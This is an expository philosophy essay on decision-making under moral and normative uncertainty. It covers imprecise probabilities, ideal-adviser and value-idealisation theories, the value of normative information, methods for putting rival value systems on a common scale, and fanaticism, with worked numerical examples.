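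The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* reports that Elga at first thought no rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both bets, but later acknowledged that one kind does. It also argues that the objection would prove too much, because people with incomparable goods face the same difficulty. If the agent compares whole plans, accepting both bets beats refusing both by $5 on every credence function. Like the donor with bundle B, she can avoid the loss by keeping to a plan.

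New evidence can also make her less certain. In Roger White's example, someone knows whether a claim is true, and you have no idea. He writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, and the claim lands face up. The coin has therefore landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your credence in heads was exactly one half before the toss, but now it can be anything from 0 to 1, like your credence in the claim. A bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails had an expected value of $2.50 before the toss, but is now incomparable with refusing it. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up.

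A credence that spans 0 to 1 has the opposite problem, since no inconclusive evidence can narrow it. This matters to *The learning trap*, a recent defence of action under deep uncertainty. *The learning trap* argues from simulations that single acts can be incomparable while policies are not. Suppose an intervention gains or loses 1 in every round, and one trial reveals which. If *p* is the probability that it helps, trying it once and continuing only if it helped is worth (*n* + 1)*p* − 1 over *n* rounds. With credences from 0.1 to 0.9, a single round is incomparable with doing nothing, but over ten rounds the policy is better on every probability in the range. If the range extends down to zero, however, no number of rounds makes the policy better on every probability.

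### Whether "winning" can settle the matter

Judging decision rules by their results doesn't decide between the two theories in Newcomb's problem. People who take one box end up richer on average, but taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the closed box holds.

A causal theorist can also admit that rational people sometimes end up poorer. In an example from *On Functional Decision Theory*, Stormy blackmails Donald, who would lose less by paying than by letting her expose him. If she had known that he would irrationally refuse to pay, she would not have blackmailed him.

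Clifton and DiGiovanni extend the point from decision rules to beliefs. Some arguments for precise probabilities show that people who violate certain norms will accept sequences of bets that guarantee a loss. To avoid this, a person only has to behave *as if* she had some prior (a set of starting probabilities) and maximised expected utility. The arguments don't establish which prior she should have, or that she must calculate with one. For example, two donors with bundle A might put R's chance of success at 1% and 0.1%. The first funds R and the second funds S, though both can avoid guaranteed losses.

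Long-run success is no better a test, because it requires many attempts with visible results. Someone who cares about the distant future will never see most of the results, and some of her decisions may be irreversible. Past success helps only if the same causes are still at work. Gut feeling may be good for judging character but bad for picking shares, and a person can't tell which kind of case she is in without some beliefs that don't rest on past success. If she thinks consequences are what matter, she also can't reject a rule just because its recommendations seem odd. Clifton and DiGiovanni consider further principles, including Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses.

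Some commenters on their essay doubted that anyone held the view it attacks. One wrote that nobody thinks avoiding guaranteed losses settles every choice. Clifton and DiGiovanni answered that such arguments are familiar, but agreed that they should have cited examples. Another commenter thought "winning" could include fitting the evidence and taking good advice, and Clifton and DiGiovanni replied that this vagueness was part of their complaint. A defender of one-boxing argued that winning means attending to which possibilities are real, since a choice can affect whether a situation arises. That may be a good reason to take one box, but it is a claim about which possibilities matter, and causal theorists would dispute it.

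Clifton and DiGiovanni describe an alternative, which is to find the plans that maximality permits and pick one using some further principle. The commenters' most damaging questions were about this alternative. Someone who repeats the procedure at every step can still end up with a sequence of choices that was worse from the start. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept this, and say that she must also exclude plans that are worse from her earlier point of view.

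Another difficulty arises even in a single choice. An adviser doesn't know whether a charity does any good. She can say nothing, recommend it regardless, or check a new report and recommend it only if the report is favourable. Suppose checking is better than silence under every probability she allows, while recommending regardless is incomparable with both. Her further principle ranks silence first, recommending regardless second and checking last. Maximality excludes silence, so she recommends the charity regardless. If she couldn't check the report, she would say nothing. Whether she recommends the charity or stays silent therefore depends on an option she wouldn't take. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that they were thinking of principles whose favoured options maximality already permits, and that in other cases it isn't obvious what to do.

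## Preferences about how one's values should be idealised

A person who can't decide how to treat risk may ask what she would think after careful reflection. The donor with bundle D also acts on the values she expects to reach. Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person, or what she really values, is whatever she would want after some improvement of this kind. If they are right, someone unsure of her values can have credences about where the improvement would lead, as she can about the weather, but she first has to know which improvement counts.

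### The ideal adviser

On an ideal-adviser theory, something is good for a person if an improved version of him would want his actual self to pursue it. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, uses two examples to explain why philosophers turned to what the improved person would advise, rather than what he would want for himself. A man may want to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach, so his actual desires can be a poor guide to what is good for him. Asking what he would want if he knew everything relevant fails in other cases. A man who wants to see a film ought to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of him would have no wish to, since he would already know. In Peter Railton's 1986 version of the theory, the adviser has full and vivid knowledge of the person and his circumstances and makes no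 errors in reasoning.

Other versions require less idealisation. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that David Lewis required only a perfectly accurate imagination, which lets the adviser grasp what each option would be like. Bernard Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, which is enough to stop a man from drinking petrol he thinks is gin.

Yudkowsky put a similar idea to practical use in 2004. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is roughly what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It relies on those wishes that would then agree with one another. He proposed that a powerful AI should begin from these wishes, because its programmers couldn't foresee everything that people might regret asking for. Railton wanted to define a person's good, whereas Yudkowsky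 wanted a way to find out, accurately enough, what people value. crazy88 and a co-author point out that an objection that would refute a definition may do little to undermine a method of approximation.

### What an idealisation changes

These proposals combine several kinds of improvement, which can affect different parts of a bundle. The first three examples below are Carlsmith's.

| What improves | Example | What changes |
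|---|---|---|
| Information | Alfred learns that his puppy is a robot without feelings | His beliefs |
| Imagination | Denny vividly pictures the lives that the price of a grand piano could save, and donates the money | His utility function |
| Consistency | Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and gives up the last preference | Her ranking, which can now have a utility function |
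| Time | A donor thinks for a year and drops her risk weighting | Her decision rule |
| Company | A man talks to people from another culture and stops treating families as the unit of concern | His ontology |

Alfred's bundle stays the same. In the other cases, one can model an idealisation as a function *r* that takes a whole bundle and returns another:

*r*(U, O, D, I) = (U′, O′, D′, I′)

Idealisation has to apply to the whole bundle because the parts depend on one another. For example, a man who stops thinking in terms of families needs a utility function that applies to individuals. His idealisation preferences (I) specify which procedures he would accept. If those procedures all lead to much the same bundle, there is a definite answer to what he would value on reflection. But these preferences can change too, so the idealised man may disagree with his former self about what counts as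 an improvement.

### Two routes with different endings

Marta has inherited some money and can fund either a malaria programme abroad or a hospice in her town. She is drawn both to an impartial view, on which everyone counts equally, and to a view on which the people around her have a special claim. Before deciding, she wants to study the philosophical arguments and spend a year caring for patients.

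If she studies first, she will later regard her attachment to the patients as an understandable bias, and will give the impartial view 90% of the weight. If she cares for patients first, the arguments will seem to leave out something important, and she will give the impartial view only 30%. Either way she reads the same books and meets the same people. Each later self also endorses the order she followed. The first thinks that early attachments would have clouded her judgement, and the second thinks that nobody can assess the arguments before looking after someone.

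Suppose that each view favours its own programme by 10 units, and that the units are equal. If the impartial view has weight *w*, the malaria programme's advantage is

10*w* − 10(1 − *w*) = 20*w* − 10

which is 8 after arguments first and −4 after experience first. If Marta gives the arguments-first route a weight of *q*, her average weight on the impartial view is 0.3 + 0.6*q*, and she should fund the malaria programme when *q* is above one third. But it isn't clear what would make one value of *q* correct. Counting the routes equally gives an average of 60% and favours the malaria programme, but treating them equally is itself a choice.

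Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* mentions a mechanism that could produce such a case. If a person becomes more attached to her principles each time she brings them into balance with everything she knows, what she learns early will have more influence than what she learns late.

### Why idealise at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why a subjectivist should improve anyone's desires. Subjectivists think that a person's attitudes make things good for her, rather than merely helping her detect what is already good. We change the battery in a watch because it may fail to show the correct time. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, the reading could never be wrong and the battery wouldn't matter. If desires create value, there seems to be nothing for improved desires to track more accurately. Relying on actual desires gives implausible results,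 but subjectivists who idealise to avoid them seem to be adjusting their theory to fit answers they already accept.

Enoch makes an exception for theories that openly revise our ordinary thinking about value. Sobel replies that leading subjectivists, including Railton and Lewis, have usually presented their theories as revisions of this kind. He also doubts that they idealise to get the answers they want, since hardly anyone can say what a fully informed person would desire.

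Sobel himself answers that some desires depend on a false impression of their object. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tries them. They want her to have an accurate impression of each flavour, and they needn't have any opinion about which she should prefer. In larger choices, information and experience likewise help someone learn what the options are like, rather than independent facts about value. A desire she still has after gaining them is more truly a desire for the thing itself.

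This is a good reason to improve information and imagination, but it doesn't obviously justify the other improvements in the table. Carlsmith asks why someone who doesn't believe in moral truth should even want to be consistent. Many people think that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. A realist has to reject one of these claims because they can't all be true. An anti-realist might just like consistency, but then it should be weighed against their other preferences, whereas in practice philosophers treat it as a fixed requirement. Carlsmith doesn't think a brute liking for consistency, or the threat of losing money through circular trades, is an adequate explanation. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked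 how different its roles can be, which is a reason to ask for a separate justification of each kind.

Sobel's answer doesn't help Marta choose a route either, because she can encounter moral philosophy for the first time only once, whereas the ice-cream testers can repeat their test in a different order.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Connie Rosati, David Velleman, Don Loeb and Sobel himself have doubted that anyone could accurately forecast every life open to a person. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anyone.

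One solution is for the adviser to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that a life remembered alongside countless others may seem very different from how it seemed to the person living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser might decide, after getting used to a superb existence, that his ordinary self would be better off dead. People also change, so a woman would have different advisers at twenty and at sixty, and they might disagree.

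crazy88 and a co-author suggest that a parliament could avoid most of these problems. An AI would simulate versions of the person from different times and along different paths of development, then let some of them vote and trade. No member would have to live every life, so nobody would need to forget anything, and disagreements would go to a vote. However, no member could compare all the possible lives, and if most paths led to madness, a random selection would produce a mad parliament. Marta's parliament would also need a certain number of members from each of her two routes, so someone would still have to choose *q*.

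In his comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky attributes the adviser's gloomy verdict to the human tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. An adviser with consistent values would judge the ordinary life by what it contains, not by how far it falls short of his own. Another commenter thinks the adviser would recommend raising the ordinary person to his level. Yudkowsky also doubts that one has to live a life to judge it. He expects that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think it a wonderful idea, and he doesn't want that opinion to count.

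That seems sensible, but it means that his present values determine which experiences are informative and which are corrupting. Reading raises the same question as drugs. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and full information would include it. After reading it she would think she had seen the truth, but at present she may regard it as brainwashing.

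Carlsmith's ideal adviser might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines it recommending a world of tiny mirrors and intricate patterns of light over a world of happy puppies, without being able to explain the appeal to him. It may understand something precious, or it may have become an alien whose values have nothing to do with his, and the theory gives him no way to tell which.

### The circle

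One solution is to idealise a person's values by whichever procedure she now prefers. Carlsmith objects that her preferences about procedures may conflict, just as her other desires do. This solution would also place those preferences beyond criticism. Yet if Marta learned that her favourite method of reflection would make her stop caring about her friends, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

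So it seems she should idealise her idealisation preferences too. But she needs a procedure for that, and choosing one raises the same question. A committee that can't agree on a voting method has a similar problem, because it would need a voting method to choose one.

She might accept a procedure only if the person it produced would endorse it. Both of Marta's routes pass this test, but so would many kinds of brainwashing, because someone with implanted values may be grateful for the process that gave them to her. The test also doesn't settle how much weight Marta should end up giving the impartial view. Suppose she prefers to begin with arguments whenever she gives that view more than half the weight, and with experience otherwise. If she starts at 51% she ends at 90%, and if she starts at 49% she ends at 30%. At either endpoint, she would choose the same route again and stay there. In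 the regress about metanormative rules, repeatedly applying compromising rules to their own outputs brought every figure to a single fixed point. Repetition doesn't help Marta in this way because she has two fixed points.

More thinking time may not help either. If ten copies of a person reflecting for a thousand years would settle her values, Carlsmith wonders why a hundred copies, or a billion years, wouldn't settle them better.

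One reply is that sensible procedures might converge, as Ngo thinks values may when people's concepts improve, but nobody knows whether they would. Another is to accept some vagueness, since most of a person's plausible idealised selves would still reject some options. Both of Marta's later selves would rather fund either programme than buy a yacht, so she can rule out the yacht without deciding which self has authority. This doesn't help her choose between malaria and the hospice.

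Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to create her values. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply refuse to follow such a self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to, and his hypothetical selves are advisers he may listen to or ignore. This avoids the circle, but Marta must then give up the hope of using idealisation to discover what she already values.

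### Three things called moral uncertainty

Gloor proposes replacing the broad term "moral uncertainty" with three narrower ideas. Someone may be *deferring to moral reflection*, setting aside her present inclinations in favour of what she would value if she were wise and well informed. She may have *under-defined values*, so that even complete knowledge of her beliefs and psychology wouldn't identify one set of values as hers. Or her uncertainty may be *metaethical*, like that of the father who told his daughter that lying is wrong.

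If every reasonable way of reflecting led Marta to 90%, she could treat her uncertainty about that figure as ordinary uncertainty and defer to the self who reached it. Because not every route does, her values are under-defined. If she also suspects that there is a fact about what people owe to strangers, she has a further reason to keep reflecting, because she might discover it.

Gloor doubts that even an excellent setting for reflection would make the answers obvious. He imagines a comfortable lakeside house where a superintelligent AI answers questions and simulates copies of the visitor who meet the arguments in a different order. The visitor would still have to decide which experiments to run and which copies to trust. She might lose herself in simulated pleasures for centuries or, with the outside world on pause, never develop the commitment that comes from facing urgent problems. Gloor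 asks why someone competent to make all these decisions can't form some moral convictions now. He thinks people should stay fairly open-minded, especially when they don't yet understand the options, but he sees no single correct time to stop reflecting.

Some people think that little matters unless moral realism is true, and so keep reflecting in case it is. Gloor accepts this wager for people who find every defensible view arbitrary, since they have nothing to lose. But someone who already has a firm conviction might lose a cause she cares about, and she has to weigh that loss against her credence in realism. Gloor compares such a person to a marathon runner who knows that sprinters have an equally good claim to be fit.

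The division matters for anyone who wants to spread credence over bundles. A credence of 0.7 in one idealised bundle makes sense if there is a definite bundle that the person would reach, but Marta's two endings aren't rival hypotheses about such a fact. Gloor makes a similar point about a person who gives several views seats in an internal parliament because she can't choose between them. The seats are only a way of coping with indecision and don't represent factual uncertainty.

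### When refining one's values pays

It might still be worth thinking further about one's values before acting. London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that under certain conditions it always is. They model value refinement as dividing an act into more specific acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and at first see only two options, fighting over it or dividing it. Then they notice that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind.

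Consider a single person whose best option, A, has a utility of U₀(A). She can divide it into two acts, which will turn out to have utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂. Let *q* now be the probability that she would do the first of them if she did A. The theorem has these conditions:

- Her present valuation equals her expected valuation after refinement, so U₀(A) is the expected value of *q* × *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *u*₂.
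- She gives some probability to *u*₁ and *u*₂ being different.
- Each of the two acts has some chance of being what she would do, so *q* is strictly between 0 and 1.
- Refinement costs nothing.

The larger of two numbers is at least as great as any weighted average of them, and it is greater whenever they differ and both have some weight. Since she can choose the better act once she has told them apart, the expected value of her best option must exceed U₀(A).

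For example, a woman values a day of volunteering at 10. She gives equal probability to two outcomes of reflection. In the first, she would value teaching and fundraising at 10 each, and in the second, she would value teaching at 14 and fundraising at 6. If *q* is one half, volunteering in general is worth 10 in both cases. But after reflecting she can choose teaching, so the expected value of her day is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 12.

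London and Mohseni also consider the case where each refinement subtracts a fixed amount from her total gain. If the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, she should continue until the next gain is smaller than that amount. With gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and 0.7 subtracted each time, she should refine twice, for a net gain of 1.6.

Refinement can resolve a conflict between two values without setting an exchange rate between them. Someone torn between honesty and kindness about a friend's bad poem may think of a reply that is both kinder and more honest than the ones she had considered. London and Mohseni show that such a discovery has a positive probability as long as her uncertainty allows for a range of such cases.

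The theorem doesn't show that Marta should reflect. London and Mohseni restrict it to making existing commitments more precise, and set aside experiences that transform what a person prefers. The altruist has no reason to read the egoist novel just because she would be pleased with the result. The theorem's conditions also assume that a person's later valuations deserve her trust, but the dispute about idealisation is over whether they do.

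### Learning about norms and learning about facts

Being unsure of one's decision rule complicates the value of learning. *The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) describes Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 or stake it on a fair coin for a mug worth 96. She has credence 0.5 in expected utility theory and 0.5 in the risk-weighted theory that squares probabilities. An oracle offers to tell her for free which theory is correct. She will gamble if it is expected utility theory and keep the sticker if it is the risk-weighted theory.

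| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Average | Average of conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Both theories rank asking below gambling, and a plain average of their verdicts ranks it last. The usual proof that free information never hurts an expected-utility maximiser doesn't apply, because Rita might learn that she should follow the other theory. Yet refusing the oracle seems foolish, just as not paying $5 for a book proving which decision theory is true seemed reckless.

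The last column gives each option's value on each theory, assuming that theory is correct, much as Podgorski's repair did for Heloise. If expected utility theory is correct, asking leads to the gamble, worth 48. If the risk-weighted theory is correct, asking leads to passing, worth 32. The average is 40, so she should ask. Russell proves that, under some technical assumptions, always valuing this kind of information amounts to accepting a dominance principle. Under this principle, she should prefer one option to another if it is at least as good on every theory she takes seriously and better on at least one, where the options are evaluated on each theory as if that theory were correct.

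This principle can lead people to avoid learning ordinary facts. For example, Rico is unsure which of the same two theories is correct. He can take 23 for certain, or accept a gamble on two fair coins whose prizes also depend on which one is correct.

| Correct theory | Prize if both coins land heads | Prize if only the first lands heads | Prize if the first lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 23 | 23 | 23 |
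| Risk-weighted theory | 96 | 0 | 32 |

On expected utility theory, the gamble and the certain 23 are equally good. On the risk-weighted theory, the gamble is worth (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22, so Rico should take the certain 23. Now suppose he can see the first coin before choosing. The risk-weighted value of the gamble is (1/2)² × 96 = 24 after heads and 32 after tails. Both are more than 23, so he would gamble whichever way the coin landed. Looking at the coin therefore amounts to accepting the gamble, so he should refuse to look.

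The conflict arises whenever a person thinks this kind of risk aversion might be rational, even if she thinks it probably isn't. Russell doesn't settle how she should respond. She could accept that normative information isn't always worth having, or she could give it priority and sometimes avoid factual information while she remains unsure about risk. She could also conclude that it is sometimes rational to avoid either kind. But if her idealisation preferences require her to welcome every free chance to learn about norms or facts, she can't always satisfy them while she gives any credence to such risk aversion.

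## Putting rival bundles on a common scale

Suppose the donor has credence 0.45 in bundle A, which counts beings, and 0.55 in bundle C, which counts each joined group as one subject. She could average each option's values on the two bundles, weighted by her credences. Option R is worth 200 on A and 20 on C, and option S is worth 100 on both. R then scores 0.45 × 200 + 0.55 × 20 = 101 and S scores 100, so she funds R.

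But each bundle's unit is arbitrary. If she first rescales each bundle so that its better option is worth 1 and its worse option 0, R scores 0.45 and S scores 0.55, and she funds S. Neither bundle's ranking has changed. To choose between the two sums, she needs an intertheoretic comparison, which compares how much is at stake according to two different normative views.

Some philosophers think such comparisons are impossible. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) quotes John Broome, who points out that total utilitarianism measures value in wellbeing and average utilitarianism in wellbeing per person, so averaging them would be like averaging a distance and a speed. Riedener replies with the case of someone who is 99% confident that all animals' welfare counts and 1% confident that only human welfare does. She can give a million mammals long, happy lives instead of lives of torture, but one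 person would get a hangnail. Surely she should do it, but she would do the same if she simply acted on the view she found most likely, without comparing anything. The case is more telling if she is only 49% confident that all animals' welfare counts. Acting on the 51% view would then mean sparing the person the hangnail, yet helping the mammals still seems right.

### Matching what two views share

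Tarsney proposes finding something that is valuable on both views and holding its value fixed. Someone who is sure that pleasure is valuable, and unsure only whether beauty is too, can give pleasure the same value on both views. Helping a separate being has value in both bundles A and C, so the donor can set that value at 1 in each. On this scale, R wins by 101 to 100.

However, helping a joined group also has value on both bundles, and on A, helping a group of ten is worth 10. Suppose she instead chooses the scale so that helping such a group is worth 10 on C too. Helping a separate being is then also worth 10 on C, since the two are equally valuable on that bundle. On C, R is now worth 200 and S is worth 1,000. The averages are 200 for R and 595 for S, so S has a much higher average. The ratio between the values of the two kinds of help differs between the bundles, so no choice of unit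 can match them on both.

Average and total utilitarianism raise the same difficulty. Matching them in a one-person world favours the total view. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) note in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that matching them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people lets the average view dominate.

Riedener also doubts that there are facts for the method to rely on. If pleasure is the only thing of value, it is hard to see what could make it true that pleasure would be exactly as valuable if beauty mattered too. Some views also have nothing in common. The woman who funds missionaries, for example, might divide her credence between a bundle that values only souls and one that values only relief from hunger. Tarsney accepts that groups of comparable theories may be few and small.

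### Giving every view an equal say

Other methods ignore what a view is about and use only the pattern of its numbers. Range normalisation makes the distance between the best and worst options the same on every view:

normalised value of *x* = (value of *x* − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Ted Lockhart proposed doing this separately for each choice, which makes the result depend on which options are available. If the donor has credence 0.6 in A and 0.4 in C, and R and S are the only options, R scores 0.6 and S scores 0.4, so she funds R. Suppose she can also help no one, which is worth 0 on both bundles. On A, R is now worth 1 and S is worth 0.5, so R leads by 0.5. On C, R is worth 0.2 and S is worth 1, so S leads by 0.8. Since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, she should now fund S, even though the added option is the worst on both bundles.

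Range normalisation also ignores everything between the extremes. In an example from MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist view that forbids lying. The absolutist view classes options only as permissible or forbidden, so the difference between lying and not lying equals its whole range, while saving a few lives is a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range. Under range normalisation, Sophie therefore mustn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

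Sepielli mentioned, without endorsing it, the alternative of equalising the distance from the average option to the best one. This method treats views that are mirror images of each other differently. Suppose one view gives four options the values 0, 10, 10 and 10, and another gives them 10, 0, 0 and 0. The distance from average to best is 2.5 on the first view and 7.5 on the second, so the method triples the first view's stakes relative to the second's.

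Variance normalisation takes every option into account. If a view gives *n* options the values *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, with mean *m*, then

variance = [(*c*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*c*ₙ − *m*)²] ÷ *n*

normalised value of option *i* = (*c*ᵢ − *m*) ÷ √variance

Every view then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, except a view on which all options are equal, which the method leaves unchanged. The table shows how much the donor's choice depends on the method.

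| Scale | R's lead on A | S's lead on C | Credence in A needed to fund R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate beings worth 1 on both | 100 | 80 | 44.4% |
| Joined groups worth 10 on both | 100 | 800 | 88.9% |
| Range or variance, R and S only | Equal to C's | Equal to A's | 50% |
| Range, with "help no one" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 61.5% |
| Variance, with "help no one" | 1.22 | 1.85 | 60.2% |

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that variance normalisation gives equally credible views equal influence on the choice. A view that values all options equally has no influence, so one can measure a view's influence by its distance from the nearest such view. With two options, each view is a point on a graph whose axes are the values of the options, and the views that value both equally form a diagonal line. The straight-line distance from a point to that line is proportional to the square root of the view's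 variance, so views at equal distances have equal variances. If distance is instead the largest difference in value on any one option, the same argument supports range normalisation.

Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. If a view gets a tiny amount of extra credence, and we don't know how the rest will be divided, the chance that this reverses a choice between two options is proportional to the gap in value between them on that view. The benefit of the reversal, as measured by that view, is the same gap. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance. Under some assumptions about ignorance, variance normalisation is the only method that makes this expected benefit equal for every view. A method based on average gaps would equalise the chance of a reversal, but a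 reversal matters more on a view where millions of lives are at stake than on one where someone avoids a pinprick.

These arguments make variance the best-supported method of its kind, but the menu still matters if the donor rescales within each choice. With two options, every such method just counts the credence on each side, which can produce a cycle:

| Option | View 1 (credence 0.4) | View 2 (credence 0.3) | View 3 (credence 0.3) |
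|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Option Y beats X with 0.7 of the credence, Z beats Y with 0.7, and X beats Z with 0.6, so the pairwise rankings form a cycle. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on this research, reports more generally that no normalisation is independent of irrelevant options if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one view dictate the outcome.

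MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer a broad version, which sets the scale once for all the choices a person might face, weighted by her initial probabilities of facing them. Adding the option "help no one" then doesn't change the scale. The broad version also allows a choice to have higher stakes on one view than on another, as telling a lie does for a Kantian. But the donor would have to know roughly where R and S rank among all possible options, and hardly anyone knows that. Tarsney adds in *Vive la Différence?* that the variance of such a large set may be undefined.

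### Comparisons grounded in norms of belief

Riedener thinks that a comparison between two views holds when certain options are better than others given a person's uncertainty between those views. He suggests that norms about what it is reasonable to believe make the comparison hold. He gives three examples of such norms: people should favour simpler sets of credences, change their credences no more than new evidence requires, and have credences that fit their explanation of how they might have gone wrong.

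Suppose the donor has always accepted bundle A and has just heard good arguments that a joined group is one subject. Those arguments don't concern separate beings, so she has no reason to revise the value of helping one of them. If C is right, her mistake was to count one subject ten times. All three norms favour the first scale in the table. But a donor who grew up among joined groups, and had rarely thought about separate beings, might reasonably hold the value of a group fixed and conclude that she had undervalued separate beings, which gives the second scale. With the same credences of 0.45 and 0.55, the first donor funds R and the second funds S.

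Riedener accepts that comparisons can vary between people in this way. But he holds that the people have credence in different versions of the views, so the same claim is not true for one and false for another. A harder problem is that his norms can conflict. In one of his cases, a woman who has always valued only pleasure begins to take seriously a view on which value lies in following moral duties. It would be simplest to give acts of kindness the same value on both views. But this might make breaking promises enormously bad on the new view, which would imply that she may have been badly wrong for years. The second norm discourages comparisons with that implication. She might also think that, if the new view is true, she overrated kindness because she received so little of it as a child.

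Riedener has no formula for balancing these considerations and expects many comparisons to be rough. For example, if C's unit could lie anywhere between the first two scales, the donor can't rank R against S while her credence in A is between 44.4% and 88.9%.

### Using the agent's own desires

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, avoids comparing the views' own numbers. A person should ask how much she would want an option on the supposition that a given view is true:

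expected desirability of *x* = the sum, over all views *T*, of P(*T*) × *d*(*x* supposing *T*)

All the values of *d* are strengths of one person's desires, so Makins thinks they already share a scale. The method also covers views that supply no numbers. The Ten Commandments forbid bearing false witness but give no measure of how bad it is, yet someone deciding whether to tell a friend that he sings badly can still ask how much she would want to be honest if the commandment were binding.

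Richard Bradley objects that a supposition is a standpoint from which to evaluate things, so comparing desires across different suppositions makes no sense. Makins replies that we compare beliefs across suppositions without trouble. For example, we can judge whether rain in London, supposing it rains in Leeds, is more or less likely than tuberculosis, supposing a positive test. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because desires lack the natural scale from 0 to 1 that probabilities have.

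The method also shifts the question to what a person desires. Under Makins's rule, someone who would care very little about distant strangers even if morality required it can give their claims very little weight. He accepts this because his subject is instrumental rationality, or how well people pursue the ends they have. Bundles describe what a person values, so using desires to compare them changes the subject less than using desires to compare moral theories. But a donor who doesn't know whether A or C captures what she cares about may not know how strongly she would want R or S if either did.

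### Putting credence directly on values

Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 to leave theories out altogether. As *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* summarises the idea, a person spreads her credence over hypotheses about how choiceworthy an option really is, whichever theory turns out to be correct:

expected value of *x* = the sum, over all numbers *v*, of P(the true value of *x* is *v*) × *v*

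The donor could set the value of S at 100 and say, without mentioning any theories, that R is worth 200 with probability 0.45 and 20 with probability 0.55. R's expected value is then 101, so she should fund R. But she could hold the same opinions about the ratio of R to S and set the value of R at 100 instead. S is then worth 50 with probability 0.45 and 500 with probability 0.55, an average of 297.5, so she should fund S.

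*Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi 2022) illustrates this objection with a man who is unsure whether he may eat fish. He finds a blog in which Peter Singer recommends maximising one function and an old manuscript in which W. D. Ross recommends another. He can divide his credence between the functions without thinking about either philosopher's theory, but he has no reason to believe that the functions use the same unit.

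Aboodi thinks that Carr's method can work when one person constructs all the hypotheses herself. Inti has conflicting intuitions about fish. If animal suffering hardly matters, she values eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, because avoiding it would frustrate her. She sees no reason why that frustration should matter more or less if animals count equally, so on that hypothesis she still values avoiding the fish at −1, and she values eating it at −6. She gives the two hypotheses equal credence, so eating scores −2.5 and avoiding scores −1, and she leaves the fish. Her comparison is justified because she held one unit in mind for both hypotheses. But Aboodi notes that it would be just as justified if she called her hypotheses theories, so the solution doesn't depend on avoiding theories. Inti's case resembles Riedener's, since both rely on what a person has no reason to revise.

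### Fanaticism

A common scale creates the danger of fanaticism, where a decision rule lets a tiny probability of enormous stakes determine the choice. In an example from *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024), someone has 99.999% credence in a moderate view and 0.001% in an extreme one. One option is worth 10 on the moderate view and 5 on the extreme view. The other is worth 5 on the moderate view and 1,000,000 on the extreme view. Their expected values are about 10 and 15, so if she maximises expected value she should take the second option, although she is almost certain that it is worse.

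Matching shared content makes such cases easy to construct. For example, a view could agree with utilitarianism about the value of saving lives but add that a lie is as bad as losing 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Even at a credence of one in a million, this view makes a lie as bad in expectation as losing 10⁹⁴ lives. Infinite stakes are a worse problem, because an option that is infinitely good on one view and infinitely bad on another has an undefined expected value.

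MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that ordinary decision theory faces the same problem with tiny chances of huge outcomes, and that the best solution there will probably work here too. Baker argues that those solutions are harder to apply here. A person may be able to put an upper limit on her own utility function, but she can't put one on a moral view she merely takes seriously. On the total view, each extra happy life adds as much value as the last. A version with a limit would be a different view, and she would still have some credence in the original.

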